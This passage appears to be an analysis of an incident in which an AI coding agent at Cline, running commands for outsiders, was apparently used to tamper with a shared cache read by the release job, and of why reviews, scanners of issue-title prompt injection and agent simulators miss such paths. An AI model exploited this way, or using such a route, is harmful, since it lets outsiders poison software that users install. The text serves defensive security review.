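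Separate reviews can find the weaknesses in this incident but may underrate them. A good reviewer might object to an agent that runs commands for strangers, and comparing the package with its predecessor did expose the intruder's change. But running commands on a temporary machine looks like a small risk unless the reviewer knows that the machine shares cached files with the release job. The agent's configuration didn't mention the cache, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have revealed the connection.

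Automated checks can have the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI and confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 of them, 429 through the title or text of an issue. Their scanner looks for the kind of opening Cline left, but it doesn't cover cache tampering, so it would not have traced the path to the release. Toxic flow analysis could also miss that path if it examined only the agent's tools, because the cache wasn't one of them.

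Testing the agent in a simulator may be misleading too. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 possible attacks in three simulators; 14 of the attacks worked on live GitHub systems. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14. The other two predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 but still matched the live result for 80 per cent of the attacks. None of the three was designed to reproduce a build system, with its stored credentials and shared files.

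Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, recommends never letting the agent most exposed to outsiders instruct the most privileged one. His example is a customer-service system in which the agent that reads customers' messages can pass requests to the agent that moves money. Cline's release job wasn't an agent and received no messages, so someone looking only for communication between agents would have missed the link. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies the package service, which separate test runs could all write to, as a similar link in OpenAI's breakout.

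A review of the whole system therefore has to cover storage as well as messages. For each component that outsiders can influence, the team can list everything it can write to, including through default settings, and then check what else reads from those places. At Cline, the list would have included the cache, and the job with the publishing credentials read from that cache.
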